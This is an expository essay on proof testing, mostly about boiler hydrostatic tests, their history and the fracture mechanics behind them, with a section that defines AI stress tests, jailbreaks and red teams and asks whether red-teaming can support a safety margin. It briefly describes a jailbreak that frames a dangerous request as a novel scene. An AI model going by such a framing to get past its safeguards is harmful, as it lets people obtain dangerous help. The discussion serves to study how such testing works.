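# Proof testing beyond operating limits for boilers and for AI systems

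## What a proof test is and how a boiler is tested

A boiler is a closed metal vessel in which heat turns water into steam. The steam pushes outward on the walls, and if the walls give way, the boiler can explode. Every boiler therefore has a working pressure, the highest pressure it may reach in use. Owners, insurers and governments want evidence that the walls can withstand more than that pressure, and for about two centuries they have gotten part of that evidence from proof tests.

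A proof test loads an item above its service load, so that survival counts as evidence of safety in service. For a boiler, the load is pressure, which the tester usually applies with water in a hydrostatic test. The tester fills the boiler completely with water, pumps the pressure to perhaps one and a half times the working pressure, and looks for leaks and damage.

The proof factor and the safety factor are easy to confuse. The proof factor is the test load divided by the highest service load. The safety factor is the calculated strength divided by the service load. Suppose a boiler works at 100 pounds per square inch (psi) and passes a test at 150 psi, and its designer calculated that it would burst at 500 psi. Its proof factor is 1.5 and its safety factor is 5. The proof factor comes from a test of this particular boiler, while the safety factor comes from a calculation that is only as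 good as the material data and the assumption that the builder followed the drawings. After the test, the owner knows that the boiler held 150 psi on one day, but can only predict that it would hold 400 psi.

### Three aims of testing

People test pressure equipment for at least three reasons, and a result that serves one well may be nearly useless for another.

The most modest aim of a proof test is to find gross defects. A missing weld, a badly thin plate or a leaking joint will often show up under pressure. In *Pressure Testing*, a talk to American boiler inspectors, Mark Lower (2024) of Oak Ridge National Laboratory gave roughly this account of the routine tests in the engineering codes. They verify that the equipment is leak-tight and its structure broadly sound, but they do not find minor fabrication defects, fatigue problems or material that lacks toughness. Lower supports this by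 noting that the minimum test pressure differs between water tests and gas tests, between codes, and between editions of the same code. Such variation would be odd if the test pressure were a precise measure of strength.

A more ambitious aim is to demonstrate a margin, which is the distance between service conditions and failure that a test result supports. The tester needs to argue that a vessel that held at the test pressure will hold at the working pressure, and for metal vessels much of that argument depends on calculations about cracks. Engineers use a separate type of test for parts whose strength they cannot calculate from the design rules. They build a full-sized sample, load it until it bursts or measurably deforms, and set the working pressure from the result. Lower notes that such tests have become less common because engineers can now compute the stresses in awkward shapes by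 finite element analysis, a numerical method that divides a structure into many small pieces.

Measuring a failure rate requires a count of failures and a count of opportunities to fail, and one boiler passing one test supplies very little of either. If three in ten boilers of some design would burst under test, a single boiler of that design still has seven chances in ten of passing. Accident records alone do not help much. The engineer Edward Marten collected 1,046 explosions, with 4,076 deaths, in an 1866 paper reprinted in his *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), but those figures yield no rate without the number of boilers at work and how long they ran. The *BULLETIN* (2008) of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, a North American organization, reported 64,699 violations in 778,085 inspections during 2007, or about 8%. This is the rate at which inspectors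 found rule violations, and a rate of explosions cannot be calculated from it.

### The hydrostatic test, step by step

The rules for an American boiler test come mainly from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose boiler code many jurisdictions have written into law. Section I covers power boilers, and paragraph PG-99 sets out the hydrostatic test. The Wisconsin Legislature prints PG-99 among the state's regulations, in the wording of an older edition. The figures for an actual test should come from the current edition, ASME's *BPVC Section I, Rules for Construction of Power Boilers* (2025). PG-99 includes little about the pumps, hoses and people around the boiler. The engineer Robert Schueler wrote a practical checklist for those in the same 2008 issue of the National Board's magazine.

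The crew first cleans the boiler, checks it for visible damage and for tools left inside, and closes or blanks off the openings. Safety valves would open long before the boiler reached the test pressure, so the crew removes them or clamps them shut, and PG-99 allows the tester to leave them out of the test. Schueler's checklist adds checks of the test rig. Temporary pipes and closures must be rated for at least the same pressure as the equipment under test, and the load on them should never exceed 90% of their yield strength, the stress at which metal begins to deform permanently. The crew needs to inspect reused fittings before each test and replace damaged bolts and nuts rather than repair them.

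Next the crew vents the air by filling the boiler until water runs out of an opening at the highest point. That opening should sit flush with the inside of the shell, because a pipe that projects inward leaves a pocket of air around it. A boiler of complicated shape may need several vents. Some air may remain in the supply pipe even after water runs from the top, so Schueler recommends raising some pressure, letting out a little water, and watching the gauge. The pressure drops at once if the boiler is full of water, but stays high and falls slowly if air remains, because the air expands to fill the space.

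The tester then checks the temperature. PG-99 requires the water to be at least as warm as the surroundings, and never below 70°F (about 20°C). Steel tends to become more brittle as it cools, so a cold test could break a boiler that would have been sound in warm service. During the later close examination, the metal may not exceed 120°F (about 50°C), a limit that Schueler says protects the people standing next to it. Pressure also rises in a sealed vessel full of water if the sun or a warm room heats it, so the crew has to keep watching the gauge even after the pump has stopped.

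Before pumping, the crew disconnects the filling hose, clears the area of anyone without a task there, and puts up barriers. The operator gradually raises the pressure to at least one and a half times the maximum allowable working pressure. PG-99 also limits the general stress in any part of the boiler to 90% of the yield strength at the test temperature. The required pressure applies at the boiler's highest point. Water adds about 0.43 psi for each foot of depth, so a gauge 20 feet below the top must read nearly 9 psi more than the target. For a test at 165 psi, the gauge's dial should go up to about 330 psi, and never to less than about 248 psi, so that the operator can see clearly when the needle reaches the test pressure.

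The crew holds the boiler at the top pressure and keeps its distance. PG-99 sets no duration for this stage and does not require a close search for leaks during it. Lower lists hold times among the things to consider in ASME's rules for pressure vessels, and adds that a longer hold makes a test more sensitive to slow leaks, especially through thick material. The operator may then lower the boiler to working pressure and hold it there while an inspector examines it up close, which keeps people away from the metal while it is overloaded.

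The inspector uses both rules and skill to judge the result. Lower explains that during the visual inspection the codes allow leakage only at temporary closures and at temporary seals where a welder will later make a permanent joint, and that the crew must direct this water away so that it cannot hide a leak elsewhere. The inspector also looks for distortion. Sound metal stretches slightly under pressure and springs back, so a bulge or a change of length that remains afterwards means that part of the boiler has yielded. The crew releases the pressure before repairing any leak. For new ships' boilers, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also requires the crew to empty and open the accessible parts after the test, so that a marine inspector can examine the inside surfaces for defects that the test caused.

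### Why testers use water

A boiler in service contains steam and very hot water, but it is tested with cool water because less energy escapes if the vessel breaks. Gas under pressure stores energy like a compressed spring, while water hardly compresses and so stores little.

Two formulas from NIST's *NCNR pressure vessel stored energy limit calculation*, a safety document of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, allow a comparison. For a gas that expands from absolute pressure P₁ to P₂, the stored energy is

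W = P₁V / (k − 1) × [1 − (P₂/P₁)^((k − 1)/k)]

where V is the volume of the vessel and k is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for air. For a liquid below its boiling point it is

W = ½ × β × P² × V

where β is the compressibility of the liquid, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pascal for water.

In a one-cubic-metre vessel filled with air at 165 psi above atmospheric pressure (about 1.14 million pascals), the air stores about 1.6 million joules. By NIST's conversion, this equals roughly a third of a kilogram of TNT. If the vessel is filled with water at the same pressure, the water stores about 300 joules, around 5,000 times less and about what a 30-kilogram weight releases when it falls one metre. The stretched metal of the shell also stores some energy, perhaps a few hundred joules for a boiler of ordinary proportions, but this amount is the same for either fluid.

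Steam poses a danger that air does not, because the water beneath it is far above its normal boiling point and only the pressure keeps it liquid. Once the shell tears, Marten explained, that pressure disappears and the whole body of water gives out its heat as fresh steam, which continues the destruction. Cool test water does not store this heat. The handbook *Steam* quotes Professor Thurston's estimate that a plain cylindrical boiler with steam at 100 psi holds enough energy to throw itself more than three and a half miles into the air.

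Pockets of trapped air remove the advantage of using water, so venting needs great care. Even in a well-vented water test, a loose plug can fly off. According to Lower, the codes allow a test with air or another gas only when the supports may be too weak for the weight of the water, the equipment may be hard to dry before a use that cannot tolerate moisture, or the water may damage an internal lining. Gas tests use a lower pressure. For a common class of pressure vessel, the pressure-test table of SLAC, a US physics laboratory, gives 1.3 times the working pressure for a water test and 1.1 times for a gas test.

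### How the test pressure was chosen

In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich, England, and killed eleven people. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a member of Parliament told the House of Commons that the causes were bad construction and the obstinacy of a person who kept loading the safety valve. A select committee of the House had already questioned many engineers, and their evidence survives in an abstract in Partington's *An historical and descriptive account of the steam engine*, printed in 1822.

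The engineers disagreed about how hard to test. Josias Jessop, a civil engineer, thought a boiler should withstand two or three times its maximum working pressure. If a boiler intended to work at 50 psi withstood 150, he said, "the presumption would be that it was secure", though he added that any boiler would wear out in two or three years. Tests in the Cornish mines were more severe. Thomas Lean, who inspected engines there, worked boilers at 40 psi after testing them to 300, and reported no damage. Andrew Vivian, also from Cornwall, recommended testing at ten times the working load and wanted owners to repeat the test at every cleaning, at least once a month. Timothy Bramah, by contrast, warned that a boiler intended for 100 psi and strained to 200 might afterwards break at 40, and he preferred a test force small enough to carry no risk of damage.

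After this testimony from experience, the committee settled on a rule about safety valves. An inspector should certify the pressure at which the valves open, and it should be no more than one third of the pressure at which the boiler had passed its proof test and no more than one sixth of the pressure the boiler was calculated to withstand. In present terms, the committee asked for a proof factor of at least 3 and a safety factor of at least 6. Tying the valve to the test was sensible, because a proof factor is meaningful only if the service pressure has a limit. The committee's report gives no calculation for either fraction.

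According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a panel in Philadelphia recommended in the same year that owners test boilers much as gunmakers tested gun barrels, but the state legislature ignored it. The first federal steamboat law followed in 1838, after the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. It required inspections but provided almost no means of enforcing them. The U.S. Congress was still unsure how to test boilers when it passed a later statute, which told examiners to report whether hydrostatic pressure or some other method was best and what limit the law should set on steam pressure in proportion to a boiler's ascertained strength. A bill before the 28th Congress (1843 to 1845) would have required inspectors to hold the test pressure for at least thirty minutes and limit the working pressure to half of it.

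Section 9 of the U.S. Steamboat Act of 1852 required inspectors to test the boilers of passenger steamers before first use and at least once a year afterwards. For high-pressure boilers, the test pressure had to exceed the working pressure "in the ratio of one hundred and sixty-five to one hundred and ten", which is exactly 1.5. Low-pressure boilers could work at no more than three quarters of their test pressure, a proof factor of about 1.33. Their test water could be no warmer than 60°F, which is below the modern minimum of 70°F. Inspectors also had to refuse any boiler that was unsafe in its form or dangerous because of bad material, poor workmanship, age or use, even if it had passed the test.

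The Code of Federal Regulations still applies the ratio of 1.5 to every new marine boiler after installation, by reference to PG-99. PG-99 sets 1.5 as a minimum for new boilers, but the Pennsylvania Code's *Hydrostatic pressure test* section, in its January 2025 version, sets it as a maximum for boilers already in the field. Pennsylvania allows at most 1.25 for locomotive boilers, and at most 1.3 for one common class of unfired pressure vessel made after January 1, 2000.

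| Rule or proposal | Date | Test pressure divided by working pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Jessop's advice to the Commons committee | 1817 | 2 to 3 |
| The committee's rule for safety valves | 1817 | at least 3 |
| Bill before the 28th US Congress | 1843–45 | at least 2 |
| Steamboat Act, high-pressure boilers | 1852 | 1.5 |
| Steamboat Act, low-pressure boilers | 1852 | at least 1.33 |
| Federal rule for new US marine boilers | 2014 edition | 1.5 |
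| Pennsylvania rule for boilers in the field | 2025 | at most 1.5 |

The factor fell by half between the Commons committee and the Steamboat Act, and section 9 of the act gives no derivation for its ratio. The factor of 1.5 is a convention that sets the test pressure somewhat above operating pressure and, in a well-designed boiler, keeps the stress below the level at which the test would do damage.

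### What the pressure does to the wall

The Steamboat Act also described a standard boiler, which was 42 inches in diameter, had iron plates a quarter of an inch thick, and could work at 110 psi when new.

Imagine cutting the cylinder lengthwise into two halves. The pressure pushes the halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the area of the cut, which is the diameter times the length. The two cut edges of the wall hold the halves together, and their area is twice the thickness times the length. Setting the two forces equal gives the stress in the wall:

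stress = pressure × radius / thickness

The formula is accurate when the wall is thin compared with the radius. For the standard boiler at its working pressure, the stress is 110 × 21 / 0.25 = 9,240 psi. Stress is proportional to pressure, so at the test pressure of 165 psi, which is 1.5 times the working pressure, the stress is also 1.5 times as high, or 13,860 psi.

The act told inspectors to rate boilers of other sizes by their strength compared with the standard, and the same formula helps with this. A boiler 48 inches across with the same plate reaches 9,240 psi of stress at about 96 psi of pressure, so it should have a lower rating and a test at about 144 psi.

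It also relates the proof factor to loss of plate thickness. If corrosion thinned the standard boiler's plate evenly from a quarter to a sixth of an inch, the stress at ordinary working pressure would be 110 × 21 / (1/6), again 13,860 psi. The plate could therefore lose a third of its thickness before working pressure stressed it as much as the test did. This holds only if the metal thins evenly and is otherwise unchanged. A local pit or a crack concentrates stress, which the formula does not account for.

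Calculating the safety factor also requires the strength of the iron. If the plate tears at 45,000 psi, a plausible figure for wrought iron, the calculated bursting pressure is 45,000 × 0.25 / 21, or about 536 psi, and the safety factor is about 4.9. A riveted seam is weaker than solid plate, so a careful designer would reduce both figures. The test at 165 psi reaches less than a third of the calculated bursting pressure, so the boiler's strength above 165 psi is known only from calculation.

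### Terms for AI systems, and the question

AI developers also test their products under conditions meant to be harder than ordinary use. In the rest of this discussion, "AI stress test" means a test of this kind.

A language model is a program that produces text, built by training a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) on a great deal of writing. Many AI systems combine a language model with other software, which may let the model search the web or run code. A query is the input that a user or another program gives the model. The model produces its answer one piece at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and because of it the same query can produce different answers.

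Temperature here is a setting, unrelated to heat, that makes the model's choice of words more or less varied. If one word is nine times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is eighty-one times as likely at 0.5 and three times as likely at 2. A tester who raises the temperature therefore sees unlikely answers more often.

A safeguard is training, a filter or monitoring meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. A jailbreak is an input that gets the system to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a request for dangerous instructions written as a scene in a novel. A red team is a group of people, sometimes with automated tools, who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find such weaknesses before others do.

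Suppose a red team sends a model a hundred thousand hostile queries, far more than the developer expects from any one user, and gets no harmful answer. The result resembles a passed hydrostatic test, and the developer might want to claim a margin of safety. A boiler inspector can justify that claim with a formula for the stress, a limit on the service pressure and long experience of how metal fails. Can an AI stress test support a similar inference, and if so, what would correspond to the boiler's pressure, wall and cracks?

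## Why surviving an overload says something about a boiler

An inspector who passes a boiler at 150 psi wants to conclude that it will hold 100 psi every day until the next test. The formula for stress in a thin cylinder is not enough to support this conclusion, because real plates and welds contain cracks, and a crack can break a wall even when the average stress is far below the strength of the metal. Whether a boiler that passed the test is safe to use therefore depends on how large its remaining cracks could be and how large they would have to grow before it broke.

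### How a crack breaks a wall

The theory began with glass. Around 1920 the engineer A. A. Griffith worked out when a crack in a brittle material will start to grow without any further increase in load. Roylance (2001), in *Introduction to Fracture Mechanics*, a set of course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents the argument as an energy balance. Lengthening a crack costs energy, because it breaks bonds and creates two new surfaces. It also releases energy, because the stretched material on either side of the crack goes slack. For a plate of unit thickness under stress σ, with a crack of length a, the sum of the two is

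energy = 2γa − πσ²a² / (2E)

where γ is the energy needed to create one unit of surface area and E is the stiffness of the material. The cost grows in proportion to the length of the crack, but the release grows with the square of the length. A short crack would cost more energy to extend than it would release, so it stays as it is. Beyond a certain length the balance reverses and the crack runs. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the point of reversal:

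σ²a = 2Eγ / π

The right-hand side contains only properties of the material, so the stress squared times the crack length always has the same value at fracture. If the stress doubles, a crack a quarter as long is enough to break the plate.

Roylance retells a story about a ship's cook who noticed a crack in the steel deck of his galley. His superiors told him not to worry, and he painted dates on the deck to mark how far the crack had grown after each spell of rough weather. Eventually the ship broke in two, and salvagers recovered the part with the dates on it.

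Surface energy alone is a poor guide to metals, in which most of the released energy goes into permanent deformation near the tip of the crack. George Irwin and Egon Orowan independently corrected the theory for this in the late 1940s. In the mid-1950s, according to Janssen, Zuidema and Wanhill (2002), in *Fracture Mechanics*, Irwin showed that engineers could equally well work with the stresses around the crack tip. They describe those stresses by a single number, the stress intensity:

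K = Yσ√(πa)

Here a is the depth of the crack, σ is the stress the wall would carry without the crack, and Y is a number, usually near 1, that depends on the shape of the crack and its surroundings. The crack grows suddenly when K reaches the fracture toughness, which is the material's resistance to such growth.

Both K and toughness are measured in units of stress times the square root of length. American engineers often use ksi√in, where one ksi is 1,000 psi. Converted to that unit, Roylance's typical toughness values are about 137 for a steel alloy, 46 for mild steel, 34 for an aluminum alloy and 0.6 for glass.

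The factor Y can determine whether a structure survives. At least two Comets, British airliners of the early 1950s, broke up in flight. Roylance calculates that a crack in the aluminum skin would have had to reach about 2.6 inches before cabin pressure made it spread rapidly, and routine inspection should have found it long before that. But the cracks started at rivet holes near the windows. When a crack reached a window, the window's width was in effect added to the crack's length.

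### What a pass rules out

Let σ be the highest stress in service and α the proof factor, so that the stress in the test is ασ. Suppose the wall contains a crack of depth a and the boiler passes. The crack did not run, so its stress intensity stayed below the toughness, which we can write as Kc:

Yασ√(πa) < Kc

Rearranging this gives an upper limit on the depth of any crack that was present:

a_test = (1/π) × (Kc / (Yασ))²

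The largest surviving flaw is the deepest crack a boiler could have and still pass the test. The tester has not found such a crack and may not know whether one exists, but any deeper crack of the same shape and position would have broken the boiler during the test.

The same calculation at the service stress gives the depth at which a crack would break the boiler in use:

a_service = (1/π) × (Kc / (Yσ))²

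If toughness and geometry are the same in both cases, they cancel when we divide one depth by the other:

a_service / a_test = α²

With a proof factor of 1.5, the deepest crack that the test could have left would have to grow to 2.25 times its depth to break the boiler at working pressure. The tester can calculate this ratio without knowing the toughness, as long as the toughness stays the same.

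Tiffany and Lorenz (1964) derived this relation at Boeing for the US Air Force in *An Investigation of Low-Cycle Fatigue Failures Using Applied Fracture Mechanics*. They wrote it inverted, as 1/α². In their example, a tank tested at 1.4 times its operating stress could still contain flaws of up to 51% of the critical size. They called the remaining 49% the tank's "flaw growth potential". The table applies the relation to several proof factors used or proposed since 1817.

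| Proof factor | Critical crack divided by largest surviving crack | Largest surviving crack, as a share of critical | Where the factor appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 83% | Gas tests of some modern pressure vessels |
| 1.33 | 1.78 | 56% | Low-pressure boilers, Steamboat Act of 1852 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 44% | High-pressure boilers in 1852; new power boilers today |
| 3 | 9 | 11% | House of Commons committee, 1817 |
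| 10 | 100 | 1% | Andrew Vivian's proposal, 1817 |

A higher proof factor rules out smaller cracks, but a severe test also breaks parts whose cracks would have been harmless in service, as Chell, McClung and colleagues (1994) point out in *Significant Issues in Proof Testing*, a review for NASA. Raising the factor makes failure more likely during the test and less likely afterwards, so the right factor depends on the consequences of each kind of failure. The review gives 1.1 to 1.5 as the typical range.

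A passed test supports two conclusions. The first is that the boiler would also have held any lower pressure on the day of the test. Stress is proportional to pressure and K is proportional to stress, so reducing the pressure reduces K at every crack, whatever its size. This property, that surviving a higher load implies surviving every lower one, is called dominance. The second conclusion, which needs more theory, is that the boiler will keep holding the working pressure for some time. To support it, the engineer needs the gap between the two crack depths and an estimate of how fast cracks grow.

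Dominance applies to the object as it was when the test began, and a heavy load can change the object. The rocket engine maker Rocketdyne loaded some components several times in succession. According to Chell and colleagues, some of them failed between the second and fifth cycles, at significantly lower pressures than they had survived on the first. They also mention a notched bar that withstood a compressive force but fractured as the force was removed, because the compression had left tension at the root of the notch. As these cases show, dominance depends on how cracks respond to stress and holds only while that response stays the same, so a tester cannot treat it as a law of logic.

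The largest flaw that could survive the test is an upper limit on the crack depth in a surviving vessel, not an estimate of it. Suppose that 5 vessels out of 1,000 have cracks deeper than this limit, 15 have cracks between half the limit and the limit, and 980 have smaller cracks or none. The test breaks the 5 and leaves 995. For a buyer of one vessel, the chance of a crack deeper than the limit falls from 0.5% to zero, but the chance of one between half the limit and the limit is still about 1.5%. For a full probability analysis of brittle metals, Chell and colleagues recommend the same procedure of cutting off the distribution of crack sizes at the largest surviving flaw and rescaling what is left.

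### When toughness varies

The ratio of 2.25 assumes that the metal at the tip of the crack is equally tough in the test and in service. Toughness varies from place to place, though, especially around welds. Suppose it lies anywhere between 80 and 100 ksi√in. In the worst case, the crack tip was in the toughest metal during the test, which allowed a large crack to survive, and later grows into the weakest. The ratio is then

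a_service / a_test = (α × 80/100)² = (1.5 × 0.8)² = 1.44

The crack now needs to grow by only 44% to become critical, instead of 125%. The scatter has reduced the effective proof factor from 1.5 to 1.2. With a proof factor of 1.25, the same scatter would leave no margin, because 1.25 × 0.8 is 1. The tester would have to raise the proof factor to 1.875 to get the ratio back to 2.25.

A cautious designer usually assumes that the metal has low toughness, but someone interpreting a passed test must assume that it had high toughness during the test, since tougher metal can pass with larger cracks. AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, a guide to structures that must stay safe despite cracks, quotes US military guidance that requires an approved upper limit on toughness for this step. The handbook adds that there are no standard design values for this limit, so the purchasing agency has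 to agree on a statistical one. Chell and colleagues found that the standard methods for measuring toughness aim for values that are safely low, and that there were no guidelines for measuring ones that are safely high.

Combining the highest toughness in the test with the lowest in service may be too pessimistic. If the metal at the crack tip is tough during the test, it is normally still tough the next day, so many analysts use a single value for both calculations. Chell and colleagues accept this if the analyst can show that toughness does not vary much in the region through which the crack would grow. That condition is reasonable for a uniform plate but much harder to meet at a weld, where the weld metal, the plate and the heated strip between them all differ. The figure of 2.25 is therefore a best case and needs separate evidence to support it.

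Testers can also exploit changes in toughness. In one of AFGROW's examples, a crack grows from the edge of a hole. Ruling out cracks longer than 0.05 inch takes a proof factor of 1.23 at room temperature, but only 1.08 at −40°F, where the metal is less tough. AFGROW also lists a US Air Force test that bent the wings of F-111 aircraft upward at −40°F after every 1,000 hours of flight. The 70°F minimum for power boilers has the opposite effect, sparing usable boilers but also allowing larger cracks to survive.

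The example of the hole also shows that the square rule is approximate when geometry changes. Under the rule, raising the proof factor from 1.23 to 1.5 should reduce the largest surviving crack from 0.05 inch to about 0.034 inch. The handbook's calculation gives about 0.0245 inch, because Y is higher for short cracks near the edge of the hole, where stress is concentrated.

### A worked vessel

An owner needs more than the ratio of crack depths to estimate how long a tested vessel will last. Another example in AFGROW's handbook relates test pressure to days of service. The vessel is a steel cylinder with an outside diameter of 40 inches and a wall 0.4 inch thick. Its maximum working pressure is 2,000 psi, and the steel has a toughness of 90 ksi√in. The owner plans to repeat the proof test every year and wants a factor of two on life, so any crack that survives a test should take at least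 two years to break the vessel.

The thin-cylinder formula, using the outside radius as the handbook does, gives a stress of 2,000 × 20 / 0.4 = 100,000 psi. This is more than ten times the working stress in the Steamboat Act's standard boiler.

Next comes the shape of the crack. The handbook assumes a half-circle of depth a, with its straight edge on the surface of the vessel, running lengthwise so that the pressure pulls it open. For this shape Y is about 0.713. It combines a factor of 1.12 for a crack that opens at a surface with a factor of 2/π for a circular front. Multiplying by √π gives

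K ≈ 1.264 × σ × √a

with stress in ksi and depth in inches.

At working pressure, this formula puts the critical depth at (90 / 126.4)², or about 0.507 inch. But the wall is only 0.4 inch thick, so the crack breaks through the other side first, when K is about 80 and still below the toughness of 90. The crack is then a slot 0.8 inch long through the full thickness of the wall. K for such a slot is 100 × √(π × 0.4), or about 112, which is well above the toughness, so the slot runs and the vessel bursts rather than just leaking. The critical depth in service is therefore 0.4 inch.

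If the vessel passes a test at 1.5 times its working pressure, or 3,000 psi, the test stress is 150 ksi. The largest crack that could have survived is then (90 / (1.264 × 150))², or about 0.225 inch deep. The formula's critical depth of 0.507 inch is 2.25 times that, as expected, but the real limit of 0.4 inch is only about 1.78 times that.

The remaining step is to calculate how long a crack takes to grow from 0.225 to 0.4 inch. The pressure in this vessel cycles five times a day between its maximum and a quarter of that, and is at its maximum for half the day. Each cycle extends the crack a little through fatigue. Once K exceeds 65, stress corrosion cracking, a chemical attack on metal under load, also extends it.

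The handbook divides the crack's growth into short intervals. In the first, the crack deepens from 0.225 to 0.264 inch, and K at full pressure rises from 60 to 65, averaging 62.5. The swing in K during each cycle is three quarters of that average, or 46.9. At this swing, the steel's growth data give 0.0000291 inch per cycle, or about 0.000146 inch per day at five cycles a day. The crack therefore takes about 268 days to grow 0.039 inch. In the next interval, stress corrosion roughly doubles the daily growth, and the crack covers a slightly longer distance in 115 days. The last two intervals take about 90 and 70 days, bringing the total to about 542 days.

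Each crack depth in the handbook's table corresponds to a proof factor, which is 90 divided by that crack's K at working pressure. From these factors we can work out what different tests of this vessel would guarantee.

| Proof factor | Test pressure (psi) | Largest surviving crack (inches) | Minimum life after the test (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.125 | 2,250 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 1.20 | 2,400 | 0.352 | 70 |
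| 1.29 | 2,570 | 0.307 | 160 |
| 1.38 | 2,770 | 0.264 | 275 |
| 1.50 | 3,000 | 0.225 | 542 |
| 1.64 | 3,270 | 0.189 | 861 |

A proof factor of 1.5 is enough for a yearly test but not for the owner's two-year interval. For two years, the handbook's graph gives a crack depth of 0.20 inch. The stress needed to rule out a crack that deep is 90 / (1.264 × √0.20), or about 159 ksi, which is about 80% of the steel's yield strength. The proof factor must therefore be about 1.59 and the test pressure about 3,180 psi.

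The guaranteed life rises faster than in proportion to the proof factor. A test at 1.2 times the working pressure guarantees only ten weeks, but raising the factor from 1.5 to 1.64 adds more than ten months. Cracks grow faster as they get deeper, so most of a vessel's life passes while its cracks are small. Each further reduction in the largest surviving crack therefore adds a long period of slow growth.

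The guaranteed life also depends heavily on the steel's toughness, which is uncertain. If the toughness were 100 instead of 90, the vessel could pass the 3,000 psi test with a crack of about 0.278 inch. At the handbook's growth rates, that crack would reach the far side of the wall after about 240 days, and the vessel would still burst, because the slot's K of 112 also exceeds 100. The guaranteed life would therefore fall from 542 days to about 240. The tougher vessel is no more dangerous, but passing the same test rules out fewer crack sizes.

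These figures illustrate a method and should not be used to rate a real vessel. The handbook uses a few coarse intervals, adds the two kinds of growth as a first approximation, and ignores the effect of the far surface on a deep crack. The formula for K also becomes less accurate when much of the metal around the crack yields. According to AFGROW, this error is on the safe side in the test, because the cracks that survive are smaller than the formula gives. Chell and colleagues explain that it can be on the unsafe side in service, because yielding reduces the size of crack a structure can tolerate. Tough metals, which tolerate large cracks, need a more elaborate analysis.

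### How survival acquired a number

Engineers tested boilers for well over a century before anyone could calculate what surviving a test meant for a boiler's later use. Chell and colleagues date the first quantitative interpretation of a passed proof test to 1959. Until then, testers used overloads to expose bad material and workmanship.

Progress before that came largely from accidents. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) describes how builders made high-pressure boilers before they understood how boilers failed. For decades, designers and operators learned from explosions. According to Janssen and colleagues, nineteenth-century engineers gradually discovered that existing flaws could start a fracture, and reduced failures by making metal with fewer flaws. Griffith's work had little influence on engineering until the 1950s. In the meantime, 145 of about 2,500 Liberty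 ships, the welded cargo ships of the Second World War, broke in two, some under very low stresses.

The problem then became urgent with rockets, whose builders used strong steels at high stress to keep tanks and motor cases light. Small cracks could break these parts. According to AFGROW, engineers first used proof tests to screen them for cracks after numerous missile launch failures at Cape Canaveral. AFGROW credits the idea to *Applied Fracture Mechanics* (Tiffany and Masters, 1965), which discussed the proof test as a way to determine the largest flaw that a pressure vessel could contain. NASA published the design criteria *Fracture control of metallic pressure vessels* (Tiffany, 1970).

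The earlier Boeing study had checked part of the reasoning by experiment. Tiffany and Lorenz measured how flaws grew in small samples of steel and titanium, then built six steel tanks, each 17 inches in diameter, and cut a flaw of chosen size into the wall of each. They burst two of the tanks and cycled the pressure in the other four until they failed. They concluded that data from the small samples could predict the life of a pressure vessel. This is good evidence for the growth calculation, although the results from one type of sample scattered so widely that Tiffany and Lorenz had to scale each result by that sample's own toughness. The experiment is weaker evidence for the proof test itself, because they proof tested the tanks before cutting the flaws, mainly to protect the staff, and so did not check whether passing the test limits the size of unknown cracks.

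The inspectors who applied the ratio of 1.5 under the Steamboat Act relied on the same physics but could not calculate it. Cracks in iron plate responded to stress in a regular way, so passing a test did limit how large a boiler's cracks could be. But the inspectors could not say what that limit was, or whether a year was a safe interval between tests. Vivian's proposal, a tenfold overload at least once a month, would have ruled out all but much smaller cracks and given those much less time to grow. Nobody at the time could have shown whether it was excessive or whether 1.5 once a year was too little. The inspectors' tests could be informative only because the boilers happened to meet certain conditions.

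### Six conditions for the inference

The derivation depends on six conditions, stated in general terms so that a reader can later check them against an AI system as well as a boiler.

1. There is a load measure with dominance. The tester can raise some quantity above its service level, and surviving a higher value implies surviving every lower one. Pressure qualifies because K rises with it at every crack in the wall. Without dominance, even a pass at a very high load would give no assurance about ordinary loads.

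2. The same failure mechanism operates in the test and in service. Fatigue and corrosion may lengthen a crack over months, but the final break in service is the same sudden fracture that the test tries to provoke. A cold-water test gives no such evidence about a plate that fails because it overheats and softens.

3. The load reaches every critical part. A pass limits the size of a crack only where the test stress exceeded the service stress. Chell and colleagues note that some components face their greatest risk during start-up, when uneven heating stresses them severely, while the proof test applies only internal pressure. A part that carries most of its stress from heat may hardly take part in the test.

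4. The service load has a known upper limit. On a boiler, a working safety valve supplies it. If the pressure in a boiler tested at 1.5 times its working pressure later rises to 10% above that working pressure, the real proof factor is 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36, and the ratio of crack depths falls from 2.25 to about 1.86.

5. Deterioration after the test is predictable. The test limits the cracks on one day, and the owner needs a growth rate to extend that limit into the future. Such rates can be fragile. When Tiffany and Lorenz wrapped some of their steel samples in a moist cloth, the samples lasted less than a tenth as many load cycles. A growth rate measured in dry air would have badly overstated the life of a vessel in a damp place.

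6. The object does not react to being tested. A load can damage steel, but steel cannot detect that the load is part of a test and hold firm only for as long as the inspector is present. A crack that would run at a given stress in service will also run at that stress in the test, provided that the metal and its surroundings are the same. For a boiler this is so obvious that an inspector has no reason to check it.

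## What a boiler test misses and what it can damage

Real boilers meet the six conditions only approximately. A boiler may pass its test and still explode at ordinary pressure, and the test itself may weaken it.

### What a cold test leaves out

Edward Marten, who compiled the records of explosions, was chief engineer of an English company that inspected and insured boilers. In 1866 he called the water test admirable for checking the workmanship of a new boiler, and perhaps the only choice for boilers too cramped to enter, such as those of locomotives. But he did not trust it alone, because old boilers known to be dangerously corroded had withstood double their working pressure without apparent injury.

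Those passes are less surprising given how much metal a boiler can lose before it fails the test. The Steamboat Act's standard boiler had quarter-inch plates. With plates that tear at 45,000 psi, it would still hold 220 psi, double its working pressure, after they had corroded evenly to about 0.103 inch. It could lose almost 60% of its metal and still pass a test at that pressure. It would burst in ordinary use once the plates thinned to about 0.051 inch.

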